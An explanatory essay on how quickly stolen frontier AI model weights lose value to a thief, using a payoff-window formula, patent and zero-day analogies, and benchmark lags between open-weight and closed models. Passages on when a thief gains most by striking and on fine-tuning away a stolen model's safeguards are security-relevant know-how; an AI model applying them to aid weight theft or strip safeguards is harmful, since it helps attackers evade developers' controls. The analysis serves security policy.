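# How fast a stolen frontier AI model loses its value

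## What is stolen and why its value falls

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called *weights*. The weights set how strongly each simple unit in the model's network acts on the next, and so determine the model's output for a given input. Developers train the model by running huge amounts of text and other data through the network and repeatedly adjusting the weights. The file contains what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

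That makes the file worth stealing, but its value falls over time, even though the copy can still do everything it did on the first day. Within a year, free models get better, the price of using AI drops, and the developer that lost the file releases a stronger model. At some point the thief would do just as well without the stolen copy.

Nobody has publicly documented a stolen model losing value for the thief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, although *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, counts at least one leak of a model that ranked among the most capable of its time. Estimates of how fast a stolen copy would lose value therefore rely on the market for models that were not stolen.

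### Closed, open-weight and frontier models

Some developers give outsiders no access to a model. Others offer a chat application, or an interface through which a customer's own software can send requests, sometimes with the option of *fine-tuning* (further training on the customer's data). In all these cases the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and the model is called *closed*, as Anthropic's Claude models are. An *open-weight* model has weights that anyone can download and run. Examples include Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

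In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control every dealing you have with it. When someone steals a closed model, it becomes an open-weight model for the thief alone.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Most developers who publish a model's weights withhold the training data and training code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users cannot reproduce the model from scratch without these. A thief who gets only the weights of a closed model therefore lacks much the same things as someone who downloads an open-weight one.

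A *frontier* model is one of the most capable that exist at a given date. A model that hasn't changed can still drop out of the frontier because other people have built better ones.

### What the file gives a thief, and what is missing

Training a frontier model takes vast computing power, data and a stock of methods, and produces the numbers called weights. A thief who has the weights can skip training and, according to RAND, needs only the model's *architecture* (the arrangement of layers and connections that the numbers belong to) and enough computing power to run the model. RAND's 2024 figures are out of date, but they show that running a model costs far less than training one, which makes theft attractive. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, while running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one.

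In the online forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one user pointed out that a weight file at least lists the blocks of numbers and their sizes, and probably gives them useful names. If some standard ingredient of the design remained unknown, the thief could try the usual candidates and see which gave the best results. Another user put the work at anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the design contained. This user recalled that getting Google's Gemma model to work properly took a fair effort, even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from. These are guesses, and the second user's range is too wide to be much of an estimate. But that user also thought the puzzle unrealistic, since a thief who can reach the weights can very likely reach parts of the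 code as well. That seems right, so not knowing the architecture would probably delay a capable thief but not stop them.

Once the model is running, the thief can fine-tune it freely, including to stop it from refusing harmful requests. The developer does not see how the thief uses the model and cannot cut off access.

A thief who takes only the weights has no training data or training code. This matters later, because the thief cannot rebuild the model or train its successor the way the developer would. The thief also lacks most of the developer's methods, although the weights reveal some of them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that stolen weights give an immediate, usable capability, while stolen methods give the capacity to build new models, one generation after another. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback,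 a technique that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it. Someone who had stolen that technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained from then on. A thief with only the weights has a single model that does not improve.

The weights are only one part of the product that customers of a closed model use. The stolen file doesn't include the software that lets the model search, run programs or work through long tasks, or the software that lets it answer many people at once at low cost. The thief also doesn't receive the later fixes and improvements that the developer can roll out to all its paying customers. A modest set of chips may be enough for private use, but serving a large public or running thousands of copies at once takes more chips than most thieves own.

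### What thieves want it for

Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, runs through the reasons someone might have. Five of them matter for the question of ageing:

- The thief can sell access, hosting the model and charging customers as the developer does.
- The thief can use the model privately with its safeguards trained away, for purposes that the developer would block, such as mass surveillance or weapons development.
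- The thief can set the model to work on the thief's own AI research, which promises most when the developer has not yet released the model to anyone.
- The thief can study the design, both by reading the architecture off the file and by questioning the model for any trade secrets that its training data happened to contain.
- The thief can resell the file, most plausibly to a state.

Banerjee doubts that some of these uses would be profitable. How quickly the stolen model loses value also depends on the use. A research group that wants to learn from its design may be finished with the file in weeks, whereas a seller of access has to keep competing with whatever the developer and others currently offer.

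### Worth only the difference

A stolen model's value to the thief depends on its advantage over the *best alternative*, the most useful model the thief could have without stealing. Stealing a model that writes excellent software brings only risk if an equally good one is free to download. Policy researchers make the same comparison when they discuss the "marginal risk" of releasing a model, which Bengio and colleagues define as the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Banerjee applies this idea to theft, arguing that if open-weight models trail frontier models by only a couple of months, frontier weights are not worth much on the margin.

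A stolen model can be worth a great deal to one thief and nothing to another on the same day, because their best alternatives differ. A software company can pay for access to the leading closed model, so a stolen copy saves it at most the bill. A group that wants help with a biological weapon cannot count on paid access, because the developer may notice; Anthropic told CBS News that it had banned and reported accounts over misuse of its models. That group's best alternative is an open-weight model. An AI developer's best alternative may be the model it has already trained.

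The *payoff window* is the period in which the stolen model gives its thief more than the best alternative would, and a simple formula can express its length. The window closes when the thief no longer has an advantage from having stolen the model, usually because many other people now have something as good. The model is still as dangerous as it was on the day of the theft, because it can do everything it could do then.

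### Three causes of decline

An invented example shows how the value falls. A gang steals a closed model called Heron. Heron completes 70 out of 100 difficult programming jobs, and the best open-weight model completes 50. Heron's developer charges $10 a job, and the gang can run its copy on rented chips for $4 a job.

*Open-weight models catch up.* Eight months later, somebody publishes an open-weight model that also completes 70 jobs. The gang's copy works as well as ever, but its advantage over a free download has fallen from 20 jobs in a hundred to none. Others catch up partly because methods spread and improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1, open-weight models that were competitive with leading American closed models on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computing power, thanks at least in part to better algorithms. Developers can also catch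 up through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, without needing its weights.

*Prices fall.* Now suppose that no such open-weight model appears, but Heron's developer moves to newer chips and better serving software and cuts its price from $10 to $3 a job. The gang still pays $4, so instead of saving $6 a job, it pays $1 more than a customer would, even though Heron is still the best model in the world. The price cut doesn't affect a thief whom the developer would never accept as a customer. For that thief, the stolen copy loses value only when the available alternatives get cheaper.

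*The developer releases a successor.* Suppose instead that the price stays at $10 and the developer releases Heron 2, which completes 85 jobs in a hundred. Paying customers now get 15 more jobs done per hundred than the gang does, and the gang's own customers have a reason to leave. A successor can also hurt a thief who could never have bought it. If the gang uses Heron to find security holes in other people's software, and the owners use Heron 2 to find and close them first, the stolen copy will find fewer holes than it did the month before.

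### Lag, catch-up time and capability gap

There are three ways to measure how quickly open-weight models catch up, and people easily confuse them. All three can be shown on a chart of capability over time with two rising lines. The upper line follows the best closed model at each date, and the lower line follows the best open-weight model.

The *capability gap* is the vertical distance between the closed and open-weight lines on one date, in points of whatever score the chart uses. The *lag* is the horizontal distance from today's best open-weight model back to the closed line, which gives the number of months since closed models were at that level. The *catch-up time* is the horizontal distance from a particular closed model's release forward to the open-weight line, which gives the number of months before an open-weight model matched it.

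A stolen model's catch-up time can differ from the lag on the day of the theft. Suppose that in January the best closed model scores 100 and the best open-weight model 88, and that both scores rise two points a month. By July the best closed model scores 112 and the best open-weight model 100. The capability gap is 12 points, and the lag is six months because the best closed model scored 100 in January. For the same reason, the catch-up time of January's closed model was six months. If a thief steals the July model and open-weight progress then slows to one point a month, open-weight models will not reach 112 until the following July, so the stolen model's catch-up time will be twelve months.

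A thief cares about the stolen model's catch-up time, which nobody knows on the day of the theft. Lags can be calculated immediately, so they are easier to publish. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates them by taking each leading open-weight model and finding the earliest date on which any closed model had scored as high. It calls this lag the "gap". In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index that combines several hard tests, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the same index. The lag alone makes this look like a close race, but the nine-point capability gap alone might not. On Epoch AI's broader index, the average lag since January 2026 was four months.

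A single score also hides differences between tasks. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 trails the top closed models overall but beats some of them at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If so, a stolen copy of one of the models it beats would have lost its advantage for that kind of work while keeping it elsewhere.

### Why the training bill is the wrong measure

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but a thief gains that amount only if they would otherwise have spent it. Development cost also doesn't reflect how a model's value changes, because it stays the same even if the model has no practical use to anyone five years after the theft, as may happen.

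The cost of reproducing a model at the same level falls over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate held and chip prices stayed the same, a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $12.5 million two years later. A newcomer would have to spend more than the cost of that run. DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million for V3 covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Still, as the cost of reproduction falls, more developers can build a model as good as the stolen one, and the stolen copy loses value if even one of them publishes the weights of such a model.

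## A simple model of how long theft pays

The length of a payoff window depends on how soon an open-weight model catches up, how old the closed model is when the thief copies it, and how long the thief needs to get the copy working. Count in months from the day the developer releases the model. An open-weight model first equals it in month C, the catch-up time. The theft happens in month a, and the thief spends another d months setting up chips and software. The copy therefore starts work in month a + d and loses its advantage in month C, so the window W is

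W = C − a − d

or zero, if that comes out negative.

If a model has a catch-up time of nine months, a thief who copies it two months after release and needs one month to set it up gets 9 − 2 − 1 = 6 months before an open-weight equivalent appears. A slower gang steals the same model seven months after release and needs two months to set it up. Its copy first runs on the day the equivalent appears, so W is zero and the theft gives the gang no advantage over downloading that equivalent. If the theft comes before release, a is negative. A thief who takes the model three months early and needs one month to set it up gets 9 − (−3) − 1 = 11 months, and for the first two of them the developer's customers don't yet have the model.

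These calculations assume that the thief's best alternative is an open-weight model. If the thief can buy access to the model instead, the best alternative equals the stolen model on release day, so C is zero. The early theft then gives 0 − (−3) − 1 = 2 months of advantage, and a theft after release gives none, apart from any money saved on access fees.

A month's delay in setting up the stolen model shortens the time the thief benefits by as much as a month's delay before the theft. The delay matters more when the catch-up time, C, is short, since one month is a third of a three-month catch-up time but only a ninth of a nine-month one.

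Using the average estimate of C in the formula can make the expected window look too short. Suppose a thief steals the model at two months, needs four more to set up, and thinks C is equally likely to be three months or nine. The average is six months, which gives a window of zero. But the window is zero if C is three months and three months if C is nine, so the expected window is a month and a half. Uncertainty about C can lengthen the expected window because a window cannot be negative.

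### From months to value

Two windows of equal length can be worth very different amounts, because a window's value is the sum of the advantage in each month. The three cases below differ in how the advantage ends. In each, the advantage is worth A = $100,000 a month when the copy starts work. In the first two, W is six months.

| Advantage, in thousands of dollars a month | Start | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 9 | Total |
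|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, then ends at once | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Falls in a straight line | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Halves every three months | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 433 |

The first total is A × W. The second is A × W / 2, because the average advantage is half the starting one. In the third case, the advantage decays exponentially with a half-life h of three months, so the total is A × h / ln 2, or about 1.44 × A × h. About $325,000 of that total comes in the first six months.

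Exponential decay never reaches zero, so in the third case the window never ends on its own. In practice, the thief stops when the advantage no longer covers the extra cost of running a stolen copy, such as the cost of hiding it. If that cost is $12,500 a month, the thief should stop after nine months.

If the advantage shrinks from the day of release, a thief who starts late also misses the most valuable months. Suppose the advantage falls in a straight line from $100,000 a month at release to zero nine months later. A thief with a working copy on the first day collects $450,000. One who starts three months after release has two-thirds of the time left, but begins at about $67,000 a month and collects $200,000.

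Open-weight models usually reduce the advantage in a way closer to the first row, because the best free alternative changes little between releases. The gang in the earlier example has Heron, which completes 70 out of 100 programming jobs, while the best open-weight model completes 50. If the gang attempts 100 jobs a month, Heron gives it 20 extra finished jobs each month. When the next important open-weight release comes in month eight and scores 70, the gang has gained 160 jobs, and its advantage disappears at once.

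An earlier release that closes part of the gap adds a step to the decline. If a model scoring 62 appears in month three, the gang gets 20 extra jobs a month for three months and 8 a month for the next five, or 100 in total. A straight-line decline over the same eight months would give 80. With many small releases, the decline would be closer to a smooth slope. But for work that needs a model of Heron's full standard, the release at 62 changes nothing and A × W holds exactly. A half-life suits prices better, because many sellers cut them at different times.

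### Benefits that stop and gains that are kept

These sums count only benefits that end when the window closes. Selling stolen access is the clearest case, because customers leave once they can get the same thing free. Other thieves gain lasting benefits, such as research results or their engineers' understanding of a design. For them, W limits how long they can collect these benefits but not how long the benefits last.

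Banerjee imagines OpenAI using an unreleased model that makes its AI research five times as fast. If a lagging country stole that model and got the same speed-up for two months, it would do ten months' research in that time and end up eight months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It would keep that gain after an equally good model became free. The fivefold speed-up is invented, and research also takes chips, which a lagging country may not have. The thief would gain on everyone else who lacked the model, but not on OpenAI, which had it first.

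A gain the gang keeps can also lose value, at its own rate. If the gang uses Heron to find security holes in other people's software, it still has the list of holes after the window has closed. The list's value then depends on how long such holes stay open.

### What patent renewals reveal about ageing knowledge

Economists faced a similar problem in measuring how fast an invention stops earning money for its owner. *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags* (Pakes and Schankerman, 1984) estimated this from patent renewal fees. Several European countries charged owners a yearly fee to keep a patent in force, and the fee rose as the patent aged. A sensible owner pays as long as the year's revenue covers the fee, so the share of owners who still pay at each age indicates how fast revenue is falling.

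In Pakes and Schankerman's model, a patent's revenue shrinks at a yearly rate δ and its renewal fee grows at a rate g. A patent reaches age t only if its starting revenue was at least the starting fee times e^((g + δ)t), a threshold that rises every year. They assumed that a few patents start out enormously valuable and most start out nearly worthless. Under this assumption, the share renewed falls at a constant rate, β(g + δ), where β describes how unequal the patents' starting revenues are. Fees grew by about 8.5 per cent a year in the Netherlands and 14.3 per cent in Switzerland, and comparing countries let them separate δ from β.

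They estimated δ at 0.25 a year, a half-life of about 2.8 years, using patent renewals from the 1930s in Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland. The 95 per cent range was 0.18 to 0.36. Earlier researchers had assumed rates between 0.04 and 0.10, or half-lives of roughly 7 to 17 years, because they treated knowledge like machinery. A survey of about 35 firms supported the faster rate. On average, the firms considered their research results virtually obsolete after 8 to 11 years.

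Pakes and Schankerman attribute the decline in revenue from knowledge to other people gaining access to it and newer inventions displacing it, since knowledge doesn't wear out as a machine does. Stolen weights lose value for much the same reasons. A thief must decide whether to keep a copy running for another month, just as a patent owner must decide whether to renew a patent.

The number doesn't apply to a stolen model. A patent owner can go to court to keep out competitors who know exactly how the invention works, but a thief has no such protection against an open-weight developer. The timing of the decay also differs. The two economists put the start of revenue at 1.2 to 2.5 years after the research spending, and in their calculation decay starts only once revenue does, whereas a stolen model keeps ageing while the thief is still setting it up.

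The smooth curve also may not show how any one patent loses value. Pakes and Schankerman got almost the same results with a more flexible curve as with exponential decay, but renewal shares describe a whole population of patents. If each patent kept its full revenue until some random day and then lost everything, the share renewed would follow a curve of the same form.

### Software flaws that last until someone finds them

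Undisclosed software flaws lose their value on a single day. A *zero-day* vulnerability is a security flaw for which the software's maker has published no fix, often because the maker doesn't know about it. An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Spies, soldiers and criminals use zero-day exploits. How long these exploits last was mostly guesswork until *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined the records of a private group that finds flaws and builds exploits for them.

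The RAND researchers had data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. For 127 of them, they could measure the time from the group's discovery of the flaw to its public disclosure by someone else, or establish that it was still secret when the study ended. To account for the flaws that were still secret, they used survival analysis, as medical trials do when some patients outlive the trial. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84. The median was about five years, but a quarter lasted less than a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a separate calculation on a broader stock of exploits, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent in a typical year and less than 1 per cent in a typical 90 days.

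Exploits in this data stopped working at a roughly constant rate, whatever their age. Each one works fully until its last day, but the value of a large stock falls exponentially. Similarly, if a thief's steady advantage A has the same chance of ending in every month, its expected value is A times its average life. This equals 1.44 × A × h, the same as for smooth decay, although a thief with one model experiences only a sudden end.

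A constant rate is a poor assumption for model weights, however. A flaw that has stayed secret for five years will, on average, stay secret for as much longer as one found yesterday. But a closed model is normally nearer to losing its advantage eight months after release than one month after, because open-weight developers are steadily improving towards a level of performance that everyone can see. They also have an easier task than people hunting for flaws. They can end Heron's advantage by building something as good by any method, whereas a zero-day lasts until someone finds that particular flaw or happens to rewrite the code around it. That is probably a large part of why secret flaws can last for years while a model's advantage lasts only months.

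The delay d also matters more for a model thief than for someone developing an exploit. Ablon and Bogart found that developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, which is less than 1 per cent of an exploit's average life. The same 22 days would use up about 8 per cent of a nine-month catch-up time.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an article on whether governments should disclose the flaws they know of, notes that the dataset is small and may be unusual. It adds that the study measured public disclosure, while critics of government secrecy worry more about rival spies finding the same flaw and keeping quiet. Public disclosure is the better measure for an analogy with model weights, because a model that another developer keeps private gives the thief no alternative to the stolen one.

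### When to use a perishable asset

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models the choice between using a secret flaw now and saving it for a more important occasion. In the model, a *resource* is any means of exploiting a weakness in a target's computers, and it has two probabilities. *Persistence* (P) is the chance that the resource will still work next year if its owner doesn't use it now. *Stealth* (S) is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner does use it now. The *stakes* are what the owner can gain from using the resource on a given occasion. The owner knows the current stakes, but knows only how likely high and low stakes are in the future.

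The owner's policy is a threshold, meaning the lowest stakes at which to use the resource. Let p be the chance that stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G the average gain when they do. A dollar next year is worth w today, with w = 0.9 in their examples. The value V of the resource is then

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

The first part covers a year in which the owner uses the resource, takes the gain and may still have it afterwards. The second covers a year of waiting. Solving for V gives

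V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by the roll of a die. With a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.1, the best policy is to use the resource on a roll of 3 or higher, which makes it worth 4.29. If stealth rises to 0.8, the owner should use it on every roll. The average roll is 3.5, so V = 3.5 / (1 − 0.72) = 12.5. An owner who waited for a six would get only 3.57.

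Waiting is therefore the better choice when stealth is low, persistence is high and very large stakes are rare. When stakes are constant, as they are for a criminal living off stolen card numbers, the best policy is to use the resource immediately and for as long as possible. As an example of impatience, Axelrod and Iliev cite China, which stopped exporting rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, during a dispute with Japan in 2010. China controlled 97 per cent of world exports and could probably have kept that threat in reserve for years. Japan gave way within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, and China could not use the same threat again.

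Copied weights are close to the case in which stealth equals persistence. They work as well after a million requests as after one, and an open-weight equivalent arrives whether or not the thief has used the copy, so the thief gains nothing by saving it. The simple model understates the case for using the copy early in one respect. In that model, a resource either works fully or not at all, whereas a stolen AI model that still works perfectly may be useless by the time the stakes are high, because everyone else has one as good.

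Conspicuous use is an exception. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a secret passphrase into a model and use it to recognise a stolen copy on a public service. He expects the developer to respond by releasing its best model and outcompeting the thief. Selling access publicly can therefore shorten the window.

The argument for patience fits the theft itself much better. Banerjee notes that a developer would probably tighten its security after a theft, so a thief might get only one chance, though he wouldn't be surprised if there were many. If there is only one, a way into the developer's network has low stealth. Its persistence is high if it depends on a secret flaw like those in the RAND data, because an average life of 6.9 years implies about an 87 per cent chance of lasting another year. The stakes also vary, since a developer only occasionally has a new, unreleased frontier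 model on its servers. A patient thief would wait for such a model, copy it while a is still negative, and start using it at once.

That reasoning is weaker if the thief could soon lose access. How long access lasts depends on how vigilant the target is, and a borrowed password or a bribed employee may be gone in weeks, so a thief relying on one should take whatever model is there. But Axelrod and Iliev also warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what they see when stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may already have the means and be waiting. The lack of any publicly confirmed weight theft up to December 2025 is therefore weak evidence that nobody has a way in.

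## How far open models trail on public benchmarks

A thief cannot know a model's catch-up time in advance, so the best guide is how far open-weight models have trailed up to now. Researchers measure this with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks on which each model gets a score. One benchmark covers only a narrow kind of work, so they usually combine many into an index and convert the difference in scores into months. At least six people and organisations did this between October 2025 and December 2026. Most of their estimates are between two and six months, but they disagree about whether the lag is shrinking.

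### Epoch AI's day-by-day count

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published the most carefully explained of these estimates in May 2026. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Some of the results come from outside leaderboards and some, according to Epoch AI, from the developers. The size of a point is arbitrary, but Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to mean the same improvement at 100 as at 140. When the index began, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of a model's *time horizon*. METR, a research nonprofit, defines time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

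For each of the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch's researchers did the following:

1. They found the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those already released.
2. They compared it with every model that had held the overall record up to then.
3. They looked for the latest date on which the record holder was not significantly better than the open-weight model.
4. They counted the days since that date.

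The average of the 148 counts is the lag.

The third step needs a significance test because every score is an estimate, and a small difference between two models may be luck. Epoch's researchers drew benchmark results at random from their full collection, allowing the same result to be drawn more than once, then recalculated every model's score, and repeated this many times. If the open-weight model beat an old record holder in at least 5 per cent of these reruns, they treated it as having plausibly caught up. They compared the two models within each rerun, so a rerun that raised all scores favoured neither.

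Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 in November 2025. By these scores, Kimi K2.6 had not reached Gemini 3 Pro's level, so on 28 May it was more than six months behind. But the uncertainty around each score is several points wide. If Kimi K2.6 outscores Gemini 3 Pro in at least one rerun in 20, the lag is measured from a later, stronger model instead, which makes it shorter.

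This rule produces the four-month average mentioned earlier. If the open-weight model's own score has to be higher than the closed model's, the average rises to six months. The 5 per cent rule counts an open-weight model as having caught up when it is probably still weaker. Six months is therefore the better guide for a thief deciding whether a free download can replace a stolen copy.

The capability gap over the same days averaged 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, the best closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models.

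Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder at raising scores on the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. Second, closed developers sometimes keep their most capable models to themselves, and a model without enough public results gets no ECI score. This omission matters for theft because an intruder on the developer's network might find one of these models.

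An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of about three months (3.5 before rounding, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3). The capability gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The study used a different method, averaging over levels of the index instead of over days. The rise from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind.

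The lag also varies widely around the three-month average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

### A lag that grows by a day every day

Raschka, who writes books and a blog about language models, published the most recent count in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on 3 December 2026. Like yaroslavvb, he counted back from each major open-weight release to the first closed model that had scored at least as high.

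| Open-weight model | Days behind at release | In months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | 4.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 | 2.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 | 5.7 |

The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. The company's *AI Trends* describes the index as an item response theory estimate. Item response theory, a technique from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together, so it can compare people who took different tests. It suits a comparison over several years because few models have taken all the same tests.

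Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The model was on a par with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because it rises by one day every day while a better closed model exists and falls only when somebody publishes a better open-weight model. If the next one came out four months after Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag would reach 184 days just before that release and average 124 days over the four months.

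The lag at release is therefore the lowest point in a cycle, while a daily average like Epoch's covers the whole cycle. Estimates of 64 days and four months may thus be consistent.

The capability gap, by contrast, changes only when a new open or closed model comes out. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Kimi's 64-day lag at release matters more to a thief than its 93-day lag in December, because 64 days is how long Kimi took to match Fable 5.1 on this index. A thief who copied Fable 5.1 the day it came out and needed 30 days to set it up would have had 34 days before a free model matched it.

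Amazon Ergo scored 323 when its weights came out on 1 December, well below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337, so it didn't improve the best free alternative. It would matter only to someone who insisted on an American model, which a thief would have little reason to do.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

The lag has fallen steeply on one widely quoted index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Using this index, yaroslavvb finds that DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind in April 2026. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) drew a straight line through the lags on the same index, and it reached zero on the date in the title.

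Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, didn't much believe his forecast. He repeated the exercise for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, and the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. The lag in coding had dropped from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other measures it had grown moderately.

Raschka published his count on the day the lag was forecast to reach zero, when the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. The comparison is inexact because the Progress Index and the Intelligence Index are different measures, and Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in the Intelligence Index since June, but 93 days is still far from zero. The straight-line forecast was also doubtful near its end. An open developer can cut its lag from ten months to two by copying closed developers faster, but to bring the lag to zero it has to make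 the same advances at least as early as they do.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against drawing a single trend line through the whole history. Cloutier and Kan's team, who write for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that each benchmark is designed to separate the models of its day and stops being informative once developers have improved their models so much that nearly all of them do well. They therefore divide the history into three eras. In the early scaling era, developers made models bigger. In the reasoning era, models learned to work through a problem at length before answering. In the agentic era, models carry out long tasks with software tools.

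In the account of Cloutier and colleagues, each era begins when a closed developer makes an advance and pulls ahead. Others then work out how it was done, reproduce it and close the gap. Cloutier and colleagues picked the leading models of each era, ran most of the benchmarks themselves, and served the open-weight models with the software and hardware in use when those models came out. For the early scaling era, the tests were short mathematics and programming problems, trivia, and multiple-choice questions. They found that open-weight models caught up with each era's first closed model in half the time it had taken in the era before.

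Some independent evidence supports the cycles. Llama 3.1 405B lost its parity when OpenAI began releasing reasoning models, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a gap that closed briefly in 2024 and reopened in 2025. The evidence for the halving is weaker, because three eras give only two halvings and Cloutier and colleagues say they chose benchmarks partly by taste.

Cloutier and colleagues' result is also compatible with Dborin's flat average, because they measure the time to match the *first* closed model of an era. Suppose a closed developer releases a breakthrough in January and a better model in March, and an open developer matches the January model in May. The catch-up time is four months, but the open developer is still behind the March model. Catch-up times can therefore keep shrinking while the lag behind the best model stays the same. If Cloutier and colleagues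 are right, the advantage from stealing the first model of a new kind will last about half as long as it did in the previous era.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. It fitted trend lines to METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In Mozilla's fit, closed models handle tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours, and open-weight models reach that level about four months later. The open-weight time horizon doubles every 3.9 months and the closed one every 5.5 months.

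If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in 11 to 15 months, depending on whether the 4.4 months is treated as a lag or a catch-up time. That calculation has the same weakness as Dborin's line, and Mozilla itself warns in a caption in its report that "the gap resets every release cycle". Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. In July Mozilla had announced that the performance gap was just 3 per cent. A gap of a few per cent in score can be the same as four months of progress, but the percentage makes it sound trivial.

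There is good evidence that open models' lag is shrinking in coding, but the evidence for AI models' abilities in general is weak. The index that shows the steepest fall in the lag has a problem at its starting point.

### Why the choice of index changes the answer

DeepSeek V3 is at the top of yaroslavvb's curve, 9.8 months behind closed models in December 2024. On the Intelligence Index, it only matched Claude 3 Opus, released early that year. In the scores that Epoch published in October 2025, DeepSeek V3 had 132.3 points, more than the 130.0 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model in summer 2024. The first closed models to score higher than DeepSeek V3 came out on 12 September 2024, so applying yaroslavvb's rule to Epoch's scores puts it about three and a half months behind.

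The two indexes differ so much partly because of their tests. yaroslavvb scored old models on the hard benchmarks of 2026 and warns that models from 2023 score so low on them that their ranking is unreliable. This probably affects models from 2024 too, though less. A lag that goes from three and a half months to two or three has barely fallen, so some of the apparent trend may come from testing old models on benchmarks that were far too hard for them.

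An index can also change its tests and keep its name, so two models can change places without either developer doing anything. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that version 4.0 dropped three familiar benchmarks at once. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52. By June, on version 4.1, yaroslavvb listed DeepSeek V4 Pro as better than every earlier open-weight model, including Kimi K2.6, which was released four days before it.

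Later that year, Kimi K3's score fell from 57 in July to 44 in September, again because of new tests. By version 5.0.1, coding made up a quarter of the index, and the rest was office work, science and general knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Open-weight models have gained most in coding, so an index that gives coding more weight will tend to show them catching up faster.

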